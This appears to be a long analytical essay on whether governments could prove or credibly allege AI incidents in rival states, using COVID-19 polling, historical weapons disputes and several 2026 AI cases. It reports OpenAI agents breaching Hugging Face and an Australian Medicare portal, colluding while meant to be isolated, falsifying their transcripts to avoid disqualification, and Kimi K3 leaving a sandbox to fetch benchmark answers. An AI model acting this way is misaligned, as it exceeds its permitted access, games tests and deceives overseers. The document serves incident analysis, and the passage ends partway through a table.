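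That distrust was common among Democrats (55%), Republicans (60%) and independents (66%), but it probably meant different things to different people. Democrats may have been thinking of the new White House page, and Republicans of Anthony Fauci and the officials who had earlier dismissed the idea of an accident. Rasmussen Reports found in 2026 that 78% of Republican voters and 53% of Democratic voters thought it at least somewhat likely that American officials had helped cover up China's role. Its interviews ended before James Erdman testified about the CIA, so his testimony cannot have caused that suspicion. But the question mentioned a cover-up of China's role, which may have encouraged people to assume there was one.

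In the March 2023 poll, two-thirds of Republicans and 35% of Democrats thought the virus had definitely or probably been released deliberately, a claim no agency had supported. Many people had evidently moved from a disputed claim about the cause to a much worse one about intent.

### Opinion in China

Chinese respondents gave very different answers. *The Politicization of COVID-19 Origin Stories* (2023) reports an online survey of 974 people in mainland China in June 2021. Asked where the virus had first emerged, 53% chose the United States, 17% China and 10% Europe, while 19% did not know. About 27% of the sample chose both the United States and a laboratory, while fewer than 1% chose both China and a laboratory.

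The sample was 91% urban, and 74% of respondents had college degrees, so it does not represent the whole country. Some people may also have been reluctant to contradict their government in a survey. But even if the survey's figures are off by many points, Chinese and American opinion were far apart that summer, when most Americans thought the virus had come from a Chinese laboratory.

The evidence alone cannot explain a difference that large, because people in both countries were judging the same outbreak. The difference could come from what they had read. Chinese media had reported on outbreaks linked to imported frozen food, and on the theory that American soldiers had carried the virus from Fort Detrick to the Military World Games in Wuhan. Someone who mostly heard those reports might have reasoned carefully and still reached the wrong answer. A survey of beliefs cannot distinguish that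 person from someone who rejected the American accusation out of national loyalty.

In an earlier poll, conducted in the summer of 2020, YouGov asked people in many countries a much less disputed question: where the virus had first been detected, whatever its origin. In China, 52% said China and 31% said the United States. Elsewhere, an average of 92% said China, including 98% of Nigerians and 97% of South Africans. So people in countries far from the rivalry agreed on where the virus was first detected, but the poll did not measure whether they believed in a laboratory accident.

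Some Chinese polls are better understood as part of China's denial than as a measure of whether people believed it. CGTN's *Should the United States be investigated by the WHO over COVID-19 origins* describes a survey in which the state broadcaster invited social media users to answer in six languages. CGTN announced that 83% wanted the World Health Organization to investigate the United States, but people who choose to answer an online poll do not represent the world, or even the broadcaster's own viewers. In September 2021, China Daily's *US criticized for failed response to pandemic and politicization of origins-tracing* reported that 98.6% of respondents to a poll by the Communist Youth League and its newspaper were angry at American behaviour.

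Most respondents in the independent survey blamed another country, yet they strongly supported reforms in China to animal markets, virus research and the frozen food trade. This result is encouraging because they wanted the precautions the accusation implied without accepting the accusation.

### Telling bias from good judgement

Most of these studies compare answers under different source labels, such as *Pravda* or Oppenheimer, or ally or rival. A difference in answers shows that the label matters, but the label also carries information about the source's record and expertise, which a sensible listener should use. Researchers would have to control for that information to detect bias.

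Researchers could tell every respondent that an accident of the alleged kind happens in 20% of comparable cases, and that the accuser alleges one in 60% of the cases where it happened and 20% of the cases where it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the correct probability that the accident happened, given the accusation, is about 43%. Half the respondents would learn that the accuser was an ally of their country, and the other half that it was a rival. If the first group answered 43% on average and the second 25%, the difference would be bias, as long as respondents believed the figures, because both groups were given the same record for the accuser. To test whether respondents believed them, researchers could ask people to estimate the accuser's error rate before they judge the accusation.

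The same test would be more useful with officials and scientists, who influence a government's response to an accusation more than survey respondents do. They know more, but they also have colleagues, alliances and reputations to protect. During the yellow rain dispute, the British government endorsed the American charge while its own defence laboratory was failing to find the toxins. A poll of the British public could not have shown whether ministers doubted the laboratory's results, or believed them and supported their ally anyway.

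## What could a government show about an AI incident in another country?

People who distrust an accuser may still accept evidence they can check themselves. For an AI incident, the amount of such evidence depends mainly on where the system acted. If it broke into someone else's computers, their owner may have a record of what it did. If it misbehaved only inside a company or a state project, the accused has nearly all the records, and outsiders depend on informants, intercepts or leaks.

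Two cases from 2026 show what evidence the first kind of incident leaves. In both, AI agents (programs that choose their own actions on a computer to carry out a task) entered systems without permission. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted responsibility, and neither victim was a rival government, so an accuser facing an unfriendly state should expect to learn less.

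### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and had identified the internal datasets and credentials it reached. It had brought in outside forensic specialists and told the police. But it did not know which AI model was responsible or who was running it.

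OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). It still didn't know on 16 July, when it contacted Hugging Face to ask about the attack's effects. Three days later it noticed intruders in its own network and began to investigate. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility the next day.

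If a foreign government had accused OpenAI on 17 July, the company could have denied the accusation in good faith. A government might know even less about what the companies on its territory are running. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told the American broadcaster VOA that before the United States and China can notify each other of serious incidents, both need rules that make their own companies report them. Until they have such rules, either government could sincerely deny an incident that had in fact happened.

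The overlapping credentials were strong evidence because each company had found them in its own records. Hugging Face's log recorded the intruder's actions. OpenAI had the rest of the evidence: the agents' instructions, the reasoning they wrote as they worked, their messages to each other, and the models themselves. OpenAI (2026) concluded from these that the agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws, and had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions.

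Evidence from Hugging Face, the victim, supported the claim that nobody had meant any harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face had little reason to make excuses for an intruder, but by then it was working closely with OpenAI, which had contributed to that account.

OpenAI also let in three outside researchers, two from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files over six days at the company's offices. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating,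 and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also corrected the account of the agents' motive, which seemed mainly to be to understand how the test's scoring worked, and only secondarily to steal the answers.

That correction is a good sign of independence. So is the fact that METR took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set the dates and questions, chose what data to supply, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims. They also acknowledged that, while drafting, they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. But unlike Joseph Needham's commission in Korea, they did their own analysis, obtained more data on request, and published a long list of what they could not establish.

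Without OpenAI's cooperation, Hugging Face could still have proved that a break-in had happened, when it happened and what the intruder had reached. The number of actions suggested an automated attacker, and Hugging Face had already noticed that the intruder's software resembled a tool for security research. The agents had also passed through accounts at other companies, and those companies' records might have led investigators to OpenAI. An American court could then have ordered OpenAI to hand over its files. A foreign government could have traced the agents to OpenAI, but probably could not have found out what anyone had told them to do.

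### The Medicare portal

The Australian government had much less evidence of its own. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The government's systems did not detect it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI’s Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament:

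- The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time.
- By 12 August OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident, after a review covering billions of agent runs.
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later.
- By 15 September the agency had confirmed that the portal had a security flaw.

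OpenAI said in its email that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. The agent had read parts of internal files and created a small test file, but OpenAI had found no sign that it had reached patients' records. Confirming the flaw made this account credible but did not show that OpenAI's agent had used it in June. To establish that, investigators would need the server's records from June or the agent's transcript. The government began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

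Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York and said the agent had found a way around blocks that told it "no". But *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) soon reported that archived copies of the website showed its own code sending visitors to a part of the system that required no login, so the agent might only have followed the site's directions. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether the event was a hack in the normal sense.

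This objection is like asking for a control sample. If ordinary visitors' computers sent the portal the same requests, those requests are not a sign of a break-in. OpenAI's email largely answers the objection, because ordinary visitors do not create test files on a government server. The company also had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own agent's misconduct.

People disagreed about how serious the breach was, partly because some were judging the harm and others were comparing the agent's behaviour with what other agents had done. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the portal held only aggregated statistics. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University, said in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) that the breach looked like "a significant escalation in seriousness" from earlier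 incidents. A hostile accuser could use Chiodo's assessment of the behaviour to make the harm sound worse.

If OpenAI had kept quiet, Australia would probably never have known about the breach. If OpenAI had sent the email and then refused to help, the agency could have confirmed the flaw and searched for the test file, but it would have had only the company's word for the agent's identity and purpose. So an AI system that reaches outside its developer's computers may leave traces with the victim, but the victim has to look for them before its logs are routinely deleted.

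### Incidents that stay inside

The Hugging Face breach was hidden at first. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's agents left their first message for one another on 12 May and reached the internet without permission on 26 May. A team at the company noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July either did not know that the agents had been communicating or did not understand what it meant. A foreign intelligence service with a source in the company might have heard that some software had crashed on 4 July, but the source could hardly have explained a cause that the managers had missed.

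Between 13 and 19 July, the week after the attack on Hugging Face, the agents took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. No outside victim had a log of this, and OpenAI had excluded it from the work of METR and Redwood. The public therefore has an independent account of the attack on Hugging Face, but only OpenAI's account of what the agents did inside its own network.

In a state project, there would not even be a company's account. An accusing government might have testimony from an engineer, an intercepted message about an AI agent that had got out of control, or a leaked transcript. Very few people have access to the logs of a secret project, so publishing any of these could expose the source. Anyone could also fabricate a transcript, and outsiders would have no second record to compare it with.

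Satellites would help less than they did at Sverdlovsk, because engineers can shut down a misbehaving AI system without leaving the building. A data centre could suddenly stop drawing power because of either an emergency or ordinary maintenance. The accusing government could perhaps persuade a close ally in private, but it would have little evidence to show a sceptical public.

### How the evidence differs from a pathogen's

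Much of the evidence at Sverdlovsk, including graves and wind readings, was outside the Soviet military's control. An AI incident may kill nobody, and it has no equivalent of the map showing that the victims were along the path of the wind.

An AI incident may not leave a "genome" either. A microbe carries its DNA into the people it infects, so doctors can recover it from them. An AI agent leaves the effects of its actions, but the model that drives it usually stays on the developer's computers. The model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, and a victim never sees them. Even if investigators could recognise a model from its style of working, they still would not know who was responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, was on sale to the public, and anyone can download and run an open-weight model.

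Logs are easier to lose than preserved tissue, and sometimes the loss is innocent. When OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the affected software in early July, they also wiped the agents' message board. Agents can interfere with records too. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had done extensive research into falsifying their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. These entries were small tests and easy to spot. But by 19 July the agents had administrator powers over the system that stored their messages, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until the following day. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any way that mattered, but could not rule it out. The system under investigation had access to the evidence about itself, whereas the gaps in the chain of custody in the yellow rain case concerned people who had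 handled the samples.

Engineers can partly address doubts about a log's authenticity by computing a short code, called a hash, from its contents and giving the hash to a neutral party straight away. If anyone later changes even one character of the log, its hash will no longer match. A matching hash proves that the log hasn't changed since the hash was made, but not that it was genuine to begin with. A victim should therefore hand over the hash within hours, and before it has anyone to accuse.

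The model may change as well. A developer can keep training it, which alters the weights, or change settings such as its instructions and safeguards. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the research model that drove most of the attack, which keeps the model out of use but preserves it for later tests. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A government trying to conceal an incident could delete the model or hand over a retrained version, and inspectors would need a hash of the model from the time of the incident to detect the retraining.

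A model's settings can also mislead honest testers. OpenAI switched off some of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for the ExploitGym test. Someone who gave the public version the same task might see it refuse and wrongly conclude that the model could not have taken part.

Digital evidence is in some ways better than physical evidence. The toxins that chemists looked for in yellow rain can decay within days on a leaf, and each laboratory received a different portion of a sample. A log remains intact, and many laboratories can examine identical copies. The victim may still hesitate to share it because it can contain secrets. Hugging Face's log referred to stolen credentials, and the company was glad it could analyse the log without sending it outside.

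### Accident or attack?

Even a perfect log from the victim might not show whether anyone had ordered the intrusion. In its first announcement, Hugging Face called the intruder an "attacker" and its actions a "campaign", which was reasonable for something that had stolen credentials, moved from system to system over a weekend and mixed in decoy activity. The agents also worked on falsifying their records, which looks like an attempt to hide a crime. But OpenAI's files showed that they did this because they believed they would be disqualified from the test if anyone discovered how they had got their answers.

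Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told VOA that AI incidents fall into two categories: accidents or unexpected behaviour during research, and deliberate attacks. Governments could use these categories to decide what to tell each other. An outsider who sees only the damage still has to work out which category an incident belongs to, and can learn little from the accused government, which would say its system had malfunctioned whether or not it had attacked deliberately.

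The intruder's target can be more informative. OpenAI's agents were looking for details of a test, which would interest few spies. Suppose half of all runaway tests leave evidence of such a target, but only 2.5% of covert operations do. That evidence is then 20 times as likely after an accident as after a covert operation, so a listener who had thought the two equally likely should become about 95% sure that it was an accident. But intelligence services can now learn from the Hugging Face case what evidence of an accident looks like. If a quarter of covert operations imitated it, the evidence would be only twice as likely after an accident, and the listener should be only about 67% sure.

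The agents' original instructions are harder to dismiss. METR and Redwood's investigators found that the agents had begun with ExploitGym tasks whose instructions limited them to one specified flaw in the target software. An accused government could support its claim of a malfunction by showing inspectors similar records. However, it might have a genuine military reason to keep them secret, so a refusal would be ambiguous, as the Soviet refusals over Sverdlovsk were in the early 1980s.

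Prompt notification also suggests that an incident was not a covert operation, because someone running one would rarely want to give up secrecy by warning a victim who had noticed nothing. OpenAI's email to Services Australia is some evidence of this kind, although it came almost three months after the event and about a month after the company had recorded it. Notification is weaker evidence if the victim was about to find out anyway.

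Some incidents will be partly deliberate. An intelligence service could order an AI agent to break into one network, then lose control of it when it moved on to a hospital. The service could truthfully deny attacking the hospital even though a rival was right to accuse it of an illegal intrusion. Outsiders would need separate evidence of who ran the agent, what they told it to do and whether it went further than they intended.

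### The false report about a Chinese ship

The accusers considered so far have had sound evidence but trouble proving their claims. In September 2026, CNN reported a case in which the evidence was wrong. The previous spring, during the American war with Iran, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to the retelling in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed Americans were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

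The analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war."

CNN relied on unnamed sources, four of whom described how far the preparations had gone. It could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Newspapers in several countries repeated the story without independently confirming it, including China's state-run Global Times, which used it to argue for US-Chinese cooperation on AI safety. The story is credible mainly because American sources familiar with the incident had little to gain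 from inventing an embarrassing American failure.

If the operation had gone ahead, the United States would probably have had to justify it by accusing China of a grave violation. The officials making the accusation would have believed it, and they could have truthfully said that it was based on secret intercepts. An outsider who asked only whether they were lying would not have discovered that they were mistaken. It took only one analyst and a chatbot to produce this mistake. The germ-warfare charges of 1952 may also have begun as a sincere mistake, but that one took reports from commanders across a battlefield.

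The second use of AI, when a chatbot put the claim into the usual format, may have done as much damage as the first. Readers treat a junior analyst's note with care when it looks tentative, but the formatted claim looked like every other report that commanders trusted. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that, according to experts CNN consulted, American agencies use different AI tools under different safety rules, with no common standard for checking their output. So if two agencies reached the same conclusion, an outsider would want to know whether both had used the same model.

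An accusation about an AI incident would be especially prone to such errors, because the logs can be too long for people to read. METR and Redwood's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes, including reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, because the commercial models it tried first had blocked the log as dangerous material. If the evidence had pointed to a Chinese or an American laboratory, sceptics on one side or the other would have questioned the choice of model.

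The accuser's best protection is to keep the original records, have people check the decisive entries by hand, and then let others repeat the analysis with different tools. It will need these safeguards even when it is right, because a government shown a genuine log of its own system's break-in could point to the Chinese ship and say that a chatbot had made the log up. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads the command where the analyst worked, warned that simple AI tools were eroding military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information.

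## Would an accusation about a foreign AI incident be believed?

Outsiders have had to judge several American claims about China and AI. An AI company accused Chinese state hackers of using its model to spy, American agencies accused Chinese developers of copying American models, and an American security firm reported that a Chinese model had got out of a test environment. No government accused a rival of hiding an AI incident in these cases, but such an accusation would raise many of the same doubts.

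### Spying with Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies and had broken into a few. It named the group GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of decisions in each attack. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by claiming to be security testers.

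Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are the internet addresses, file names and other traces that let organisations check whether the same intruder has entered their systems. Other specialists doubted that an AI could do so much with so little help, especially as Anthropic admitted that Claude had invented some of its results. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked the motive, telling an alarmed American senator that people were using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. The Chinese government denied involvement and said it opposed hacking.

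Anthropic had the transcripts and little reason to invent the misuse of its own product, so the attacks probably happened. The figure of 80 to 90% deserves more caution, because it makes Claude sound powerful and nobody outside the company could check it. The charge against the Chinese state was the hardest for outsiders to assess, because Anthropic published little of its evidence.

### Copying American models

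The second dispute is about distillation, or training one AI model on the outputs of another. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had made "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies used distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly.

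The ministry's reply was partly a denial and partly a defence. If distillation is common, Chinese companies have probably done it too, and the dispute is about whether they broke any rules. To judge that, outsiders would need to see which accounts sent which questions to the American models, and those records belong to the American companies. If the three agencies relied on the same records, their joint warning does not independently confirm the companies' claims.

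Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked the government to consider restricting the release of open models linked to unauthorised distillation. Such restrictions would hurt some of their cheapest competitors. That commercial interest is a good reason to ask for the account records, but not to assume that the copying never happened.

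### The Kimi K3 test

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training the model on Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export to China, and of distilling American models on a large scale. Moonshot has not responded.

In August an American firm, Frontier Security, made a narrower claim that outsiders can test. It had been measuring Kimi K3's skill at cyber defence in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access but blocked only incoming connections. Kimi K3 discovered this while inspecting its surroundings, then got the test's answers from the code-sharing site GitHub and used them. It did not break into anyone's computers. Yaron Singer, the firm's chief executive, called the behaviour "specification gaming", meaning that the model met the literal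 goal of the test while defeating its purpose.

Singer nevertheless thought the episode showed that Kimi K3 lacked internal guardrails. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether to blame the model or the sandbox. Frontier had built the test with software from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026), AISI blamed the way Frontier had configured the software. That article appears to be machine-written, so AISI's reported position needs better confirmation.

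The claim also changed as it spread. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* describes the sandbox as one from the British government's institute. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), a machine-generated entry in an incident database, places the tests themselves in Britain. The database compiles press reports, and the OECD warns that its contents are not the organisation's official views, but someone who saw the entry might think that an international organisation had confirmed an escape from a British government facility.

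Because Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, other laboratories can download the model and test it in a sandbox with the same gap. They should also run the same test on other models as a control. Frontier's own researchers said that other models with strong reasoning could probably find the shortcut, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. Suppose Kimi K3 looks up the answers in eight runs out of ten. If comparable American models do so in seven, the result is mainly about AI agents in general. If they do so in one, Moonshot's training or safeguards are probably different. The testers should also publish the model's instructions, since ignoring an order to stay offline is worse than using a connection nobody had forbidden.

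Outsiders can repeat the test on a public model, which makes the Kimi K3 claim much easier to check than most accusations about AI. However, repeating a test shows only what a public model tends to do, so it cannot establish what an unreleased model did in a Chinese laboratory six months earlier.

### "Fearmongering" and a "hoax"

On 14 September 2026 Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. He was responding to a question about an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI development to slow down worldwide but also for the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China. *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, mentions the call for a slowdown but not the chip restrictions.

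Guo did not spell out a motive, but the state-run newspaper Global Times did. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and said its real aim was to contain China. The newspaper had a point about Amodei's policy, since Amodei did ask for measures that would hold China back, but this has no bearing on whether AI systems are getting harder to control. Guo was also responding to a proposal rather than to evidence of an accident, so his remark is only a rough guide to how Beijing would answer an accusation.

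Global Times thought the warnings served Washington, and President Trump dismissed them on similar grounds. According to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, he called the idea of AI taking over "a hoax" and said critics were playing into the hands of people who wanted to stop the technology, possibly including China.

Chinese sources have acknowledged some of the same risks. A paper co-written by the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek warns that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy", according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a column in The Korea Times by Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg. A Chinese government safety framework published in September described a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raised the question of whether AI could exceed human control. These sources have no obvious reason to help Washington, so they should carry more weight with people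 who distrust American warnings.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating. If it isn't, listeners should start with a lower probability that a Chinese laboratory has lost control of an advanced agent. But Thorbecke points out that Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents, so that probability may not stay low for long.

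### Who would gain from an accusation?

An American accusation would help to justify export controls. The United States tightened its restrictions on technology for China days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026. The Chinese Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. If American officials had announced a Chinese AI accident that week, many listeners would have taken it as an argument for the new rules. American companies would also gain if customers came to distrust cheap Chinese models. And after OpenAI's agents broke into other people's systems, a Chinese incident would mean that American companies were not the only ones blamed.

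China has its own reasons to accuse American companies of hiding accidents. It wants access to advanced chips, and Xi presents the country to the developing world as a pioneer of open-source AI. Evidence of concealment would help with both. After China's calls for an inquiry into Fort Detrick, some listeners would also wonder whether a new accusation was more retaliation.

So far, Chinese commentators have been able to use failures that Americans revealed themselves, as Global Times did with the false report about the Chinese ship. In the same newspaper, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) argued that winning the AI race would not protect the winner from shared risks.

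The number of known American incidents is a poor measure of which country has more accidents. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, warned that Chinese developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and others could have had containment failures even though they had disclosed none. By early August, press reports were listing Meta among the companies whose models had escaped tests. Suppose one country has ten incidents and discloses eight, while another has twenty and discloses two. Someone who counts disclosures will think the first country is four times as accident-prone, when it has had half as many accidents.

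### The case against discounting

There are also reasons to take such an accusation seriously. An American administration that calls AI takeover a hoax has something to lose by announcing that a Chinese AI system has escaped human control. It could blame Chinese carelessness rather than the technology, but some voters would ask whether the same thing could happen at home. An accusation from that administration is therefore better evidence than one from a government that constantly warns about AI. Whether the US or China made the accusation, it would also put talks between them at risk.

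Ignoring a true accusation could also do harm. If an AI agent is still spreading, it may reach a government's own hospitals while that government waits to trust the accuser. But the government can search its own systems for the agent before deciding whether the accuser is right. A search has little downside, so it makes sense on much weaker evidence than joining the accusation would require.

### A hospital in a third country

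In a hypothetical case, an intruder shuts down a hospital's computers in a third country. One government says that an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in a rival state and caused the damage, and that the rival is hiding this. Before the accusation, outsiders think there is a 20% chance that the laboratory's agent was responsible, or odds of 1 to 4.

An ally thinks the accuser would make the accusation in 60% of cases where the laboratory was responsible and 20% of cases where it wasn't. The accusation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the ally's belief that the laboratory was responsible from 20% to 43%. A neutral government trusts the accuser less and thinks it would make the accusation in 40% of cases where the laboratory wasn't responsible. This lowers the ratio to 1.5, so the neutral government's belief rises from 20% to only 27%.

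The hospital then gives its logs to specialists from two countries with no stake in the dispute. They find that the intruder took its commands from servers the laboratory had rented, and they check the rental records themselves. They would find this in half of the cases where the laboratory's agent was responsible and in 2.5% of the cases where it was not, for instance because criminals had taken over the servers, so the finding has a likelihood ratio of 20.

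| Evidence | Ally | Neutral government |
|---|---|---|
| Before the accusation | 20% | 20% |
| Accusation alone | 43% | 27% |
| Accusation and separately checked logs | 94% | 88% |
| Accusation based only on the same logs | 83% | 83% |

An accuser may know nothing beyond what the logs show, as in the last row. Outsiders should then count the logs only once. The ally and the neutral government both end at 83%, because their different opinions of the accuser no longer affect the result.

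Logs that link an attack to a laboratory's agent do not prove that anyone concealed an accident. Suppose a neutral government is 88% sure that the agent was responsible. If it was, the government thinks there is a 70% chance that nobody ordered the attack, and if nobody did, a 50% chance that the rival state knew and hid it. The probability that the state concealed an accident is then 0.88 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 31%. The accuser would do better to announce that the agent came from the laboratory and ask the rival state what it knew than to allege a cover-up it cannot prove.

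### Making an accusation more credible

The example depends on a victim willing to share its logs. A hospital in a neutral country has less reason to favour either side than a victim in the accusing country, and it can publish its evidence without exposing the accuser's spies. The accuser can help by releasing indicators of compromise, as Beaumont wanted Anthropic to do. If three hospitals in different countries then find the same traces in logs that predate the accusation, the accuser could hardly have planted them all.

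Confirmation by another state is most persuasive when that state would have preferred a different answer. Britain is a close American ally, but its interests in Chinese AI are mixed. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that banning Chinese open-weight models would hurt British firms that can't afford the fees of the largest American laboratories. It cites an estimate that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. It recommends that Britain build on the AISI's technical credibility instead of joining the rivalry.

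The institute's reported dispute with Frontier Security is a small sign that it does not simply endorse American claims about Chinese models. But it was also defending its own software, so it was not a neutral judge. Beijing could also object that the institute works closely with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Confirmation from Brazil or Singapore might look more neutral, provided that country's specialists had the skills and access to do their own analysis.

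The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) is a useful example of stating uncertainty. One test measured how well models can turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the next-best open-weight model, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target. The strongest models did so on about half of the 41 tasks. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 attack steps on average, and the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

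The institutes warned that the simulated network had no active defenders, and that they had switched off safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability. They gave Kimi K3's overall score a wider margin of error because it came from a single set of tasks. They also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. This supports part of Singer's complaint, although helping a user who asks for an attack is different from leaving a sandbox unasked. The results showed American models ahead, which suited Washington, but they also made the Chinese model look less dangerous than someone trying to raise alarm about it would want.

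A government making an accusation could state how confident it is in each part of its claim. It might say that it is almost certain an intruder entered the hospital, thinks the rival's laboratory was probably the source, and does not know whether anyone ordered the attack. It could also say what evidence would change its assessment, such as the agent's original instructions. This would make a less dramatic headline, and officials might later drop the caveats, as they did with COVID-19, but others could compare their speeches with the original assessment.

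### Standing investigators

Investigators are more credible if governments agreed on their methods before anyone knew whom the findings would hurt. There are two models for this in chemical and biological weapons investigations.

The UN Secretary-General's mechanism grew partly out of the yellow rain inquiry, and the General Assembly gave it its present form in 1987. Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate a suspected use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons. The mechanism has no permanent inspectors. Governments nominate experts and laboratories in advance, and the Secretary-General assembles a team for each investigation. The team needs the host state's permission to enter. In 2013, inspectors working under the mechanism confirmed that sarin had been used near Damascus, but they had no mandate to say who was responsible. They were already in the city to examine earlier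 allegations when the attack took place, and they reached the area within days.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, is a stronger inspectorate. It has permanent inspectors and sends samples to at least two laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member state. That state cannot refuse, though it can shield unrelated secrets. No state had used this power by 2025, perhaps because a demand that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. In 2018 the members authorised the organisation to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Syria and Russia rejected its findings against the Syrian air force, but neutral governments had a detailed report to judge.

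Neither arrangement covers every concealed accident. The UN mechanism covers the use of weapons, so a leak like the one at Sverdlovsk would not clearly qualify, and the 1972 convention on biological weapons has no inspectorate of its own. Even less exists for investigating AI accidents. The table compares the two bodies with the national AI institutes and evaluators who work inside AI companies, such as the researchers from METR and Redwood Research who studied OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face.

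| | Who can start an inquiry | Access | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General's mechanism | Any UN member | With the host state's consent | Whether someone used a banned weapon |
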